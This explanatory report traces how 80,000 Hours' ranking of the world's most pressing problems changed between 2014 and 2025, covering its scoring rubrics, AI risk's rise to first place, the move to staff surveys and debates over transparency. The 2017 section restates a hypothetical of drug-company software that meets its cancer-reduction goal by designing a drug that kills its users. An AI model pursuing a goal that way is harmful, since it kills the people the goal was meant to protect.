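# How 80,000 Hours' ranking of the world's most pressing problems changed, 2014–2025

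## What the list is, and how it looked in 2014 and 2015

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free careers advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it at Oxford in 2011. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career, based on working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It grew out of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and it writes mainly for people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries who have some choice about what they work on. By early 2026, it counted more than 10 million readers of its website and over 3,000 people who said they had changed their career plans because of it.

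Much of 80,000 Hours' advice depends on a single ranked web page, *Our list of the most pressing world problems*. 80,000 Hours calls a problem pressing if an additional person or dollar is likely to do unusually much good there, given what others already do. Risks from advanced AI are at the top of the list in late 2026, but in 2014 AI did not have its own entry.

The condition "given what others already do" reflects what economists call thinking on the margin, which means asking how much good the next person or dollar would add, not how much all the earlier ones did. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* uses malaria as an example. The charity Malaria Consortium sends medicine first to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine is scarcest. As it raises more money, it moves on to regions with less malaria, where the same donation saves fewer lives even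 though the disease is as deadly as before.

80,000 Hours compares problems on three factors. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do, neglectedness is how few resources it gets, and solvability is how much progress extra resources would buy. For malaria, scale depends on how many people fall ill and how badly, neglectedness on how much of the medicine is already paid for, and solvability on whether the medicine works. The factors roughly multiply, so if one problem is ten times bigger than another but otherwise alike, an extra person working on it achieves about ten times as much. A huge problem can still rank low if many people already work on it. 80,000 Hours accepts that, as a result, the list "would need to be totally different" if everyone followed its advice. It is also "pretty sure" that the present order is wrong somewhere.

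80,000 Hours does not divide its time exactly according to the ranking, because its team is small and puts more work into problems where it thinks it has good advice to give. It can also rename an entry, or merge another into it, without changing its view of how much the problem matters.

80,000 Hours overwrites the page each time it revises the list, so this history relies on archived copies, dated announcements and reprints. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), a reprint from January, states that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do about as wide a range of tasks as a person) might arrive "as soon as 2030". The same sentence on the current page reads "within the next decade".

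### Beginnings in global health

The founders first chose global health as the problem to work on. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* traces this to 2009 and a comparison of incomes. Someone on the US poverty line is about 20 times richer than the world's poorest 800 million people, so money should go about 20 times as far in helping those people. The philosopher Toby Ord then showed Todd data on how much ill health various treatments prevent per dollar. The best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Mistakes in the original analysis overstated the top result, but Todd says the best treatments stayed far ahead after the correction. Picking the best treatments might add another factor of five, for a hundredfold gain over ordinary work on poverty in a rich country. Many of the people at 80,000 Hours began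 giving at least 10% of their income to global health charities.

But Todd and his colleagues wondered whether, if one switch of focus could multiply a person's impact by 100, another could multiply it again. By the time they published a table of causes, global health ranked sixth.

### The 2014 table

Todd published 80,000 Hours' method on 19 December 2013 in *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*. The three factors were then called importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, borrowed from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and 80,000 Hours used the word "causes" for what it now calls problems. In January 2014 it applied the method to eleven causes in *Which cause is most effective?*. In its scores, 5 meant "very high, relative to the others", 3 meant average and 1 meant low. 80,000 Hours didn't publish totals, so the last column below adds up its scores.

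| Cause, in the printed order | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Improving decision making | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
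| Immigration reform | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Geoengineering research | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Biomedical research | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Developing world economic empowerment | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The order mostly follows the sums, but research policy, with 9.5, sits above two causes with 10. Multiplying the scores doesn't explain the order either, since factory farming then gets 32, research policy 31.5 and global health 30. The differences are tiny, and the scores were rough. Biomedical research, for example, has a 2 for importance in the table and a 2.5 in the text underneath. 80,000 Hours told readers not to read too much into the order, called the entries "informed guesses", and said that the numbers did not correspond to any scale. It had applied the framework intuitively, and added the mathematics later, with *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*.

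The top two causes were prioritisation research, which studies which causes and policies do the most good, and promoting effective altruism, which means building up the people and money ready to act on the answers. Neither deals directly with a problem like disease or war, and 80,000 Hours came to call such entries meta problems. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) announced their removal. In 2014, 80,000 Hours argued for prioritisation research on the grounds that causes differ enormously in effectiveness and hardly anyone was studying the differences. It counted three major organisations with annual budgets under $2 million, while philanthropy and government aid spent hundreds of billions. It argued for promoting effective altruism because each dollar put into GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, had moved more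 than $7 to high-priority work.

80,000 Hours had an interest in both causes it scored 5/4/5. It promoted effective altruism itself, and its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, supported prioritisation research. It admitted this, but said its ratings matched its activities because it had chosen work it thought valuable. It was more concerned that it might later cling to this view because of the effort it had already put into the work. Its explanation for the match is believable, but gives outsiders no extra reason to trust the two scores. Its checking doesn't help much either, because it discussed the causes most with strategy researchers at the same parent charity.

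AI and pandemics both fell under the third entry, global catastrophic risks, which covers worldwide disasters such as a severe pandemic or nuclear war. The familiar measures in its description included pandemic surveillance, asteroid tracking, early warning of natural disasters and campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. AI appeared under "an unusual view we take seriously", which was that some of the largest risks would come from technologies that might emerge this century. The examples were synthetic biology, distributed manufacturing and AGI.

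This category got the full 5 for uncrowdedness, partly because top foundations spent only 0.1% of their resources on it. 80,000 Hours gave it a 4 for importance because it was unsure whether direct work on the risks beat other ways of protecting the long-run future. The category lost the most points on tractability, where it got a 2. Nobody could say with much confidence which measures would reduce the risks, and some might increase them. For example, research into the dangers of synthetic biology could accidentally turn up a dangerous application. Asteroid tracking clearly worked, but GiveWell had found that it had little room for more funding. Even a 4 for tractability would have left the category a point behind the top two. Because everything from asteroids to AGI was scored together, the table doesn't show where AI would have ranked alone.

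Global health had the opposite profile. It got the only 5 for tractability in the table, because randomised trials had shown that insecticide-treated bed-nets cut malaria, at several thousand dollars per life saved. But it got only a 2 for importance, which 80,000 Hours split into immediate impact, long-run impact, help with other causes, and value of information (how much you learn about which causes are best by working on this one). 80,000 Hours normally gave long-run impact more weight than immediate impact. Global health did very well on immediate impact, but 80,000 Hours knew little about whether better health today was a particularly good route to a flourishing society later, and it expected to learn little more from such a well-explored field. Factory farming also got a 2 for importance, largely because of the long-run criterion, even though some 60 billion animals were raised for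 food each year.

The best use of money can also differ from the best use of a career. Bed-nets are a good purchase for donors because they need little additional skilled labour, so GiveWell, which advises donors, could favour them while 80,000 Hours directed people planning careers elsewhere.

All of this depends on contestable assumptions, which 80,000 Hours spelled out. The second half of its *Which cause is most effective?* sketches what might top the list for readers who disagree with them.

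| If you... | The list might start with |
|---|---|
| give future people less weight | promoting effective altruism, factory farming, global health, prioritisation research, immigration reform |
| doubt that the future will be good overall | prioritisation research, promoting effective altruism, factory farming, decision making, research policy |
| doubt that faster technological or economic progress is good | prioritisation research, promoting effective altruism, catastrophic risks, factory farming, decision making, geoengineering, research policy |
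| are more sceptical of claims that an intervention is unusually good | promoting effective altruism, prioritisation research, global health, immigration reform, factory farming |
| trust common sense more | global health, promoting effective altruism, factory farming, biomedical research, prioritisation research, economic empowerment |
| trust common sense less | prioritisation research, promoting effective altruism, catastrophic risks, research policy, factory farming, decision making, immigration reform |
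| want to be fairly certain of doing good | promoting effective altruism, prioritisation research, global health, factory farming, research policy |
| are sceptical, trust common sense and care less about the long run | global health, biomedical research, economic empowerment, promoting effective altruism, factory farming |

80,000 Hours found it reassuring that its top two problems stayed on top through most of these changes, but this is not a separate test.

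The same people sketched the alternatives by the same intuitive method and published no new scores. The sketches do show which entries were robust. Promoting effective altruism appears in all eight, as does factory farming, which was only fifth in the main table. Catastrophic risks, third in the main table, appear in only two. The entry that contained AI appeared only for readers who cared about people far in the future, expected that future to go well and would accept a low chance of success.

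### The four big challenges

The next snapshot dates from April 2015 and is a different sort of document. 80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges* (2015) describes the causes that had "gathered the most support" among people involved with the organisation:

1. ending extreme global poverty
2. ending factory farming
3. protecting the world from global catastrophic risks
4. working out how to make the greatest impact

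80,000 Hours numbered the four challenges but gave them no scores and did not claim that the first ranked above the fourth. The order is therefore not evidence that global poverty had risen to the top or that prioritisation research had fallen from first place to last. The fourth challenge combined the top two entries from 2014, research into priorities and building a community around it. 80,000 Hours added that the four were "not settled" and that it wouldn't be surprised if the community shifted its focus.

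The page's account of what people supported fits the other evidence from the time. In *What Cause(s) Do You Support?*, Gaensbauer (2015) listed the results of the 2014 survey of effective altruists. Poverty came first with 579 respondents, AI risks had 332, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) had 301 and animals had 296. Gaensbauer warned that the sample might not represent the whole movement.

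The treatment of AI had changed since January 2014. Under the third challenge, 80,000 Hours briefly mentioned biological threats, nuclear threats and runaway climate change, then gave most of the space to AI. It reported that more and more people saw dangerous AI as the most important field within catastrophic risks, and cited public support from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. It conceded that AI might not be the most immediately pressing issue, but said it could be especially dangerous and was among the most neglected. Only a handful of researchers and a couple of million dollars were going into reducing the risk, while tens of thousands of computer scientists were working to make machines more powerful and autonomous. The case rested on scale and neglectedness. On tractability, which had been AI's weak point in 2014, 80,000 Hours suggested doing more research and looking into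 regulation, but didn't argue that either would work.

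## 2016 and 2017: numerical scores put AI risk first

80,000 Hours put AI risk at the top of its list in 2016, the year it began giving problems scores that represented actual quantities. In its December review, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported nine new problem profiles, articles that make the case for and against working on one problem. It had also worked with the Global Priorities Project, a research group, to build its first quantitative framework, which it used to rate each area.

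80,000 Hours soon rewrote the framework, and announced the new version on 13 February 2017 in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. The rubric and AI scores below come from that version, so they may differ a little from what readers saw in 2016. Two points meant a factor of ten in both versions.

### How the scores work

The good done by one more dollar, or one more year of work, is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three ratios:

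> good done per extra dollar =
> (good done ÷ share of the problem solved)
> × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources)
> × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is scale, the second solvability and the third neglectedness. When you multiply them, everything cancels except good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar is a bigger percentage increase for a small field. If the world spends $10 million a year on a problem, an extra dollar increases spending by one ten-millionth, which is a thousand times the percentage increase it would make if the world spent $10 billion.

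The cancelling only works if solvability has the right units, but before 2017 it was a qualitative score. The rewrite defined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. 80,000 Hours thought this made the model mathematically clean, but admitted the scores were still hard to assign.

In scoring neglectedness, the rewrite also stopped counting work that helps with a problem only incidentally. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from general biomedical research, which is far bigger than the field that studies ageing. Counting only the smaller field makes ageing look very neglected. A lower solvability score corrects for this, because doubling a small field achieves less when people outside it are already doing most of the useful work.

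The scores are logarithmic, like the Richter scale for earthquakes. Two extra points mean ten times as much, and one point means about three times as much. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the three scores can simply be added. These are the upper rows of the scale rubric, without its column for the incomes of the world's poorest people:

| Scale score | Cut in extinction risk | Rise in world output per year | Years of healthy life saved per year | 80,000 Hours' example |
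|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | end the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics |
| 14 | 1% | $100 trillion | 1 billion | eliminate extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1% | $10 trillion | 100 million | cure cancer |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 trillion | 10 million | raise aid by a third and spend it on cash transfers |
| 8 | 0.001% | $100 billion | 1 million | end land use restrictions in major US cities |

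The other two rubrics fit in one table:

| Score | Neglectedness: yearly spending | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Solvability: share solved by doubling the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 0.1% |

### AI risk: 15 + 8 + 4

A reprint of the 2017 text of Robert Wiblin's AI risk profile for 80,000 Hours gives the scores and the figures behind them. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Removing a 1% risk would score 14 for scale and removing a 10% risk would score 16, so AI got 15, which corresponds to a risk of about 3%. Annual funding of $10 million gave it 8 for neglectedness. Wiblin thought doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, which gave it 4 for solvability and a total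 of 27.

The 1% is a share of the existing risk, so a doubling would cut a 3% risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people in the field. If a doubling means 100 more, each would lower the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points. In the framework's conversion table, a total of 27 on the logarithmic scale is equivalent to roughly 300,000 years of healthy life saved per year by one extra person. 80,000 Hours called such figures "extremely approximate" and preferred to use the scores only for comparing problems.

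Wiblin estimated the chance of a "serious catastrophe", while the rubric covers extinction or a comparable loss of future value. If only one in ten of these catastrophes were that bad, AI's score would fall by two points. Solving 1% of this problem is also hard to define. If a slightly flawed design for a superintelligent machine is as deadly as a very flawed one, the first 99% of the research might achieve nothing by itself. The framework handles this by using expected value, so a 1% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving 1% of it, though someone still has to guess the 1%.

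A problem loses points as its funding grows, even if the danger stays the same. The later AI profile put the risk at about 10% and funding at about $100 million a year, and still estimated that doubling the funding would remove 1% of the risk. By this report's calculation, not 80,000 Hours' own scoring, those figures give 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 26. The tenfold growth in funding lowered the total by two points, and the higher risk estimate raised it by one. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Rachel Sadoff quotes intermediate scores, with neglectedness down to 7 and scale and solvability unchanged from the original scores.

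### Why 80,000 Hours put AI first

Wiblin started from the idea that machines far more intelligent than people could change the world as much as agriculture and the industrial revolution did. He pointed to AlphaGo, a program that beat a professional at the board game Go in October 2015 and one of the world's top players five months later. Some experts had expected this to take at least another decade. He also cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. More than half of the 29 who replied saw more than a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2050, though people who took the subject seriously may have been more likely to reply.

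Wiblin described the danger of a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal. In his example, a drug company tells its software to reduce the incidence of cancer. The software follows this instruction exactly by designing a popular preventive drug that kills all its users years later, before they are old enough to develop cancer. He thought almost any goal that researchers had so far proposed would lead to similar failures.

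He expected the world to spend $9 million on AI safety in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015. It was spending over 100 times as much on making AI more powerful, and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research.

On tractability, the weak point in 2014, Wiblin argued that recent research had clarified how intelligent systems go wrong, and that a young field's easiest discoveries are still ahead of it. He added that even if useful research were impossible for now, people could build a community ready to do it later. These are reasons to expect some progress, but they don't establish the specific figure of 1% per doubling, and he conceded that nobody knew how fast progress would be.

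Wiblin also listed objections. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake people gradually, without any one machine becoming especially powerful. Others thought it was too early for research to be useful. Wiblin answered that people buy fire insurance without being sure their house will burn down, and that surveys suggested perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. Nearly all the experts he named as sources for the profile were already working on the problem or funding it, so they were unlikely to tell him it was unimportant.

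In a similar account many years later, Todd writes that 80,000 Hours asked what the next transition on the scale of the industrial revolution might be, and decided in 2016 that AI was the most likely candidate. He mentions the Go result and says many researchers began predicting human-level AI within our lifetimes. Both reasons are in Wiblin's profile, so Todd didn't add them in hindsight. But 2016 was less of a turning point than his account suggests, because 80,000 Hours already regarded AI safety researchers as one of the most pressing talent gaps in 2015 and published a guide to the career that year. The Go matches probably strengthened a view that 80,000 Hours already held.

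In *Best problems to work on?*, the researcher Anders Sandberg called 80,000 Hours' overview "lovely" and plotted its scores in three dimensions, but he disagreed with its order. He ranked nuclear war as the most urgent risk to humanity's future, followed by biotechnology and then AI. Nuclear war seemed to him the most probable of the current dangers, though he allowed that AI might still come first for research groups able to do something about its neglect.

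### The ten areas

80,000 Hours rated ten areas in 2016. It "recommended" AI risk, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research. The other seven were "sometimes recommended", meaning they were pressing but a reader might do even more good elsewhere. AI risk scored highest and health in developing countries lowest.

Four others had profiles that year. 80,000 Hours published *Why and how to work on nuclear security* (2016) and *The case for and against using your career to combat smoking* (2016) in April, and *The rent is too damn high* (2016), on land use reform, in May. The fourth profile was on biosecurity. The Borgen Project's *Top Problems in the World That Can Be Solved* describes a slightly later list of eleven that included climate change. Factory farming probably took the remaining place.

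The AI scores in the table below are 80,000 Hours' own, from 2017. The other numbers come from applying the 2017 rubric to figures in its profiles, and a dash means those figures aren't enough to determine the score. Only the positions of the first and last rows are meaningful.

| Area | Category in 2016 | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | recommended | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
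| Promoting effective altruism | recommended | – | – | – | – |
| Prioritisation research | recommended | – | – | – | – |
| Nuclear security | sometimes recommended | – | – | – | – |
| Biosecurity | sometimes recommended | – | – | – | – |
| Factory farming | sometimes recommended | 10–12 | 6–8 | – | – |
| Smoking in the developing world | sometimes recommended | 12 | 4–6 | – | – |
| Land use reform | sometimes recommended | 8 | 6–8 | – | – |
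| Climate change | sometimes recommended | – | – | – | – |
| Health in developing countries | sometimes recommended | – | – | – | below 21 |

The factory farming figures come from a later exchange on a discussion forum, where a reader, OmariZi, asked why AI ranked so much higher when the two problems had similar ratings in words. 80,000 Hours replied that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by 0.01% to 0.1%, which made AI's scale 100 to 1,000 times larger.

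80,000 Hours' *Smoking in the developing world* estimates that the world loses around 100 million years of healthy life a year to the problem, and that spending to reduce it is $100 million to $1 billion. *Land use reform* estimates that looser building rules would be worth about $100 billion a year. Its main text assumes annual spending of at least $100 million on the problem, but a footnote uses $10 million, which changes the score by two points. Land use may have scored higher in 2016, because the 2017 rewrite lowered the value of economic growth in rich countries.

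Nuclear war was not in the top category, even though 80,000 Hours thought it could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions through its effects on agriculture. Governments and think tanks already took it seriously, which made it harder for one more person to change the outcome.

A problem's score also depends on how broadly 80,000 Hours defines it. Fighting malaria will look better than improving global health, because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours considered both results valid, but warned that comparing a narrow problem with a broad one could mislead, and that a motivated person could exploit this. AI had just moved from a broad category to a narrow one, which partly explains why it ranked first.

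On its current list, 80,000 Hours says it has ranked AI and catastrophic pandemics "as top issues since 2016". This is right for AI, but biosecurity, if it was already one of the ten, was only in the "sometimes recommended" category. The statement therefore holds for pandemics only if "top issues" includes everything on the 2016 list. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, the later profile that replaced the one from 2016, does have the "recommended" label.

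Although AI ranked first, only four of the 32 career changes that 80,000 Hours had rated most valuable over two years involved AI safety or machine learning, according to its 2016 review. Half were moves to effective altruism organisations.

### Global health in last place

Health in developing countries ranked sixth of eleven problems in 2014, thanks to the highest tractability score in the table. In 2016, 80,000 Hours rated AI over a thousand times more promising than health. A thousandfold difference is six points on the scoring scale, so if AI already had 27, health had less than 21. Work on health would still do a lot of good by ordinary standards, since a score of 20 corresponds to one person saving two lives a year.

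The change of scale put global health at a disadvantage. On the old 1-to-5 scores, a problem could gain as much from tractability as from any other factor. The new rubric caps solvability at 8, so even a perfect score would put health only four points ahead of AI on that factor. Neglectedness goes up to 12, which counts against health because governments and large foundations already spend heavily on it.

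The two problems are also measured in different units, extinction risk for AI and years of healthy life for health. The rubric converts between them by treating a 1% cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. The thousandfold gap depends on that conversion rate. To close it by changing the rate alone, you would have to value the 1% cut at less than a million years of healthy life a year, about what is lost to malaria in six days.

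80,000 Hours values reducing extinction risk so highly mainly because of the people who might live later. *The world's biggest problems* illustrates this with a future of a million generations, one per century for 100 million years. But 80,000 Hours called the exchange rates "extremely uncertain" and said of its judgement calls, "We don't fully explain our reasoning, which is hard to make explicit." Readers could take a six-question quiz to see how different assumptions changed the ranking.

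Rejecting the exchange rate doesn't necessarily put global health first. Without any conversion between the units, there is no single ranking. Among the problems measured in years of healthy life, smoking would still rank above health in general, assuming it was one of the ten.

Even if you count only people alive today, AI can still come out ahead on Wiblin's figures. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 7.5 billion people. Cutting the risk by 0.03 percentage points would then save about 2 million lives on average. That works out to around $5 per life if it takes a single extra $10 million, or around $500 if it takes $10 million every year for a century. Bed-nets cost several thousand dollars per life saved. According to the current list, AI would plausibly stay on top for readers who care only about people alive now, provided they expect transformative AI soon. Global health might come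 first for readers who share that focus but doubt transformative AI will come soon, set aside animals, and prefer problems where they can be confident of helping.

The ranking therefore depends at least as much on the risk estimate and the guess about solvability as on concern for future generations. Sadoff objects that 80,000 Hours puts a hypothetical disaster above suffering that is happening now and that people know how to relieve, and that it gives no source or explanation for its risk estimate of up to 10%. The fire insurance comparison doesn't answer this, because insurers know how often houses burn down. Sadoff is less convincing in calling a 1% reduction negligible, since preventing even a small share of an enormous harm can be worthwhile if it is cheap enough.

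The thousandfold lead is a product of several guesses, and it would roughly disappear if the risk, the share solved by a doubling and the exchange rate were each ten times too high. Michael Plant (2019), in *Doing Good Badly?*, an Oxford thesis that MacAskill helped to supervise, concluded that the method needed moderate rethinking and, once rethought, was less illuminating than its users had hoped. 80,000 Hours was reasonably confident that one problem beat another when their totals differed by four points or more, but it did not believe that any problem was 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, as some of its scores implied.

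## 2018 to 2024: scores dropped, pandemics redefined, factory farming raised and climate change lowered

By August 2022, 80,000 Hours had stopped scoring problems and was rating them in words. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained why in December 2023 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Koehler was replying to Vasco Grilo, who had asked in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank problems* (2023) whether the ranking came from combining individual people's ratings and, if so, whose.

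### From scores to surveys

Koehler said 80,000 Hours dropped the scores because the rough calculations behind them didn't determine its views, and because the numbers suggested more precision than the estimates had. Scale, neglectedness and solvability still shaped the ranking substantially, but 80,000 Hours didn't add them up. Koehler didn't say whether the calculations had ever determined its views. If they hadn't, AI's thousandfold lead over global health in 2016 only expressed a judgement already made, and correcting one of the guesses behind it might not have changed the order.

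Under the new process, Koehler asked staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed the results internally, and decided how to combine them, without a vote or formula. Koehler started from the previous list, changed it in response to surveys, feedback or world events, and admitted having an outsized influence on the result. The process had become formal only that year, when 80,000 Hours had two research staff. The organization didn't publish the surveys and often changed the order before rewriting the articles.

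Benjamin Hilton's August 2022 AI profile shows how 80,000 Hours rated a problem without scores. Hilton's best guess was a 10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, though some experts put it at 0.5% and others above 50%. He estimated that the world had spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks in 2020, and that about 300 people worked on them directly, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. When a reader asked how there could still be so few, Hilton replied that he had counted strictly, leaving out people who were still training and 80,000 Hours' own staff. These figures are now far out of date. By March 2026, 80,000 Hours said only that fewer than 10,000 people worked on these risks.

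Hilton gave no figure for solvability, only the phrase "moderately tractable". In 2017, a reader who thought that doubling the work would remove 0.1% of the risk instead of 1% could take two points off AI's total and see how the order changed. Readers can't make that kind of adjustment with "moderately tractable" or a private survey. Starting from the previous list keeps the order more stable from survey to survey, but it also preserves old judgements, including any that came from the scores.

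### The dispute over transparency

Grilo thought the process mattered because so many people relied on it. In a 2022 survey of effective altruists, 58% of about 3,480 respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. Grilo suggested combining the advisers' rankings by a fixed method, as forecasters usually do, but knew of no research showing that this works better when there are only a few opinions. Grilo also suggested scoring whichever factors actually drove the views. Koehler wasn't sure that this deserved scarce research time and expected the false precision to return. That is a fair objection to new scores, but not to publishing the average of the survey rankings next to the final list, which would have shown where Koehler had overruled the advisers.

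Others in the thread asked about the advisers. The website listed six, all with close ties to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the lives of future generations is a key moral priority. Koehler said that 80,000 Hours consulted many more people than it listed and ideally wanted advisers with both shared values and expertise. Koehler added that it mainly struggled to find credible experts in its network who had time, and that people who shared its values tended to be keener to help. This explains why the group leaned towards longtermism, but it doesn't correct for it. If longtermists agree that extinction risk matters more than malaria, their agreement is weak evidence for anyone who isn't a longtermist.

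A university teacher who was wary of sending students to 80,000 Hours unless they were longtermists brought up the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that preventing extinction this century secures a vast future only if the risk also stays low afterwards. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk raises the average to five, a gain of one century, and the gain is the same if the constant risk is 10% or 1%. But if all later centuries were safe and humanity had a million of them ahead, removing the same 20% risk would be worth 200,000 centuries.

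Koehler replied that 80,000 Hours had discussed Thorstad's arguments, and that the arguments implied reducing existential risk probably didn't have "astronomical" value. It could still be very valuable, Koehler said, but it couldn't be the only test of whether something was a top priority. The teacher thought this understated the criticism, because more plausible assumptions would seriously weaken some of the calculations that put risk reduction first.

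Koehler's concession matters more for much smaller risks than for AI, because the case for prioritizing those risks depends more on future generations. AI could still rank high if only people alive today counted.

The teacher also wanted the biggest careers organisation in effective altruism to be neutral between longtermists and everyone else. Koehler answered that 80,000 Hours wasn't trying to be partisan, but thought that a key way a problem can be pressing is by affecting the long-run future. In another thread, *Should 80 000 Hours have more near termist career content*, 80,000 Hours replied that it would need far more capacity to cover many more areas.

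Grilo's most specific complaint was that climate change ranked fifth among the top problems while animal welfare and global health weren't in the top category. Grilo proposed separate rankings for goals such as near-term welfare, economic growth and lower extinction risk, and thought animal welfare and global health were more likely than climate change to come first in one of them. Koehler replied about the process but didn't address this comparison. Ten months later, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of the top category and factory farming into it, without mentioning the thread.

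### From biosecurity to engineered pandemics

The pandemic problem has had several names since 2014. The dates below mark each name's earliest known use, so the last two may be older.

| Name | Earliest known use | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks | January 2014 | pandemics as one example, along with asteroids, nuclear weapons and AGI |
| Biosecurity | 2016 | biological threats as a separate problem |
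| Global catastrophic biological risks | March 2020 | natural or man-made biological disasters that could threaten humanity's future |
| Catastrophic pandemics | March 2024 | the same worst cases, in plainer words |
| Engineered pandemics | January 2026 | pandemics from pathogens that people have made or modified |

The 2020 name came with a much stricter definition. Gregory Lewis, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the new profile for 80,000 Hours. The EA Forum's *Global catastrophic biological risk* dates it to 9 March, and 80,000 Hours released an audio version on 15 April. Lewis focused on disasters that could derail humanity's long-term future, which he guessed would require the deaths of about 10% of the world's population. He acknowledged that this threshold was highly controversial.

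It excluded some enormous problems. In a worst-case model, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs kills 100 million people over 35 years. Lewis left resistance out because humanity had lived without antibiotics for most of its history and would survive losing them. He also thought COVID-19 was very unlikely to reach the threshold, though he called it a humanitarian crisis.

Looking only at the worst cases also makes engineered pandemics seem more dangerous than natural ones. Lewis cited a 2008 survey that asked about the deadliest single pandemic before 2100. The median respondent gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance of killing at least a million people and an engineered one 30%, but put the chance of human extinction at 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. Lewis gave the survey little weight, but his own reasoning also pointed to engineered pathogens, because a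 person could design a virus for maximum damage and evolution doesn't select for that.

80,000 Hours later added a shorter introductory profile and kept Lewis's as the full report. The shorter profile used the name "catastrophic pandemics", which also appears in *Videos on the world's most pressing problems, by 80,000 Hours* (Bella, 21 March 2024). 80,000 Hours gave no reason for the new name, but it is easier for newcomers to understand.

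80,000 Hours didn't announce the switch to "engineered pandemics" either. The label was on its list by 22 January 2026, when Small Wars Journal reprinted the list. The linked profile is still titled *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* and still discusses natural outbreaks. A likely reason for the new label is the profile's view that natural pandemics are probably becoming more frequent but less damaging, while the danger from engineered ones is almost certainly growing.

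Narrowing the problem to engineered pandemics makes it look far more neglected. The profile cites an estimate of about $130 billion a year in spending on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks of all kinds. 80,000 Hours puts spending on engineered pandemics alone at $1–2 billion, roughly a hundredth as much. On the 2017 rubric, that difference adds about four points for neglectedness, and a four-point lead was once enough for 80,000 Hours to feel reasonably confident that one problem was more pressing than another. A lower solvability score should offset some of that gain, because vaccines and disease surveillance also protect people against engineered pathogens.

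80,000 Hours gives two different ratios of investment in climate change to investment in engineered pandemics. The ratio is over 10 to 1 in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* and 500 to 1 on the list itself. The first fits spending on all disease outbreaks, and the second fits the narrower figure.

### The October 2024 update

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours reorganised the list into three categories: top problems, emerging challenges, and other pressing problems. It gave its reasons in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*.

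| Problem | December 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory farming | problems many readers prioritise | top problems |
| Climate change | top problems, in fifth place | near the top of other pressing problems |
| Global health | problems many readers prioritise | other pressing problems |
| Little-studied issues | similarly pressing but less developed areas | emerging challenges |

80,000 Hours put global health in a new category because it had abolished the old one. Nothing in the update suggests that it considered global health less pressing than before. Factory farming, however, rose in the ranking, and climate change fell.

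80,000 Hours raised factory farming in its ranking after Hilton wrote a new profile of it. The profile's headline figure was 1.6 to 4.5 trillion farmed animals killed each year, but the species listed add up to roughly 430 to 780 billion, most of them shrimp and other crustaceans. The 2014 table had used 60 billion, so much of the increase comes from counting more kinds of animal. Research by Rethink Priorities, a think tank, suggested that very low estimates of these animals' capacity to suffer were hard to justify. 80,000 Hours still gave animals less weight than people, but considered the scale of the problem extreme.

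80,000 Hours called factory farming highly neglected, with about $410 million a year going into it, but neglectedness can't explain its rise in the ranking. On the 2017 rubric, that amount scores about 5 for neglectedness, below the 6 to 8 that factory farming scored in 2016.

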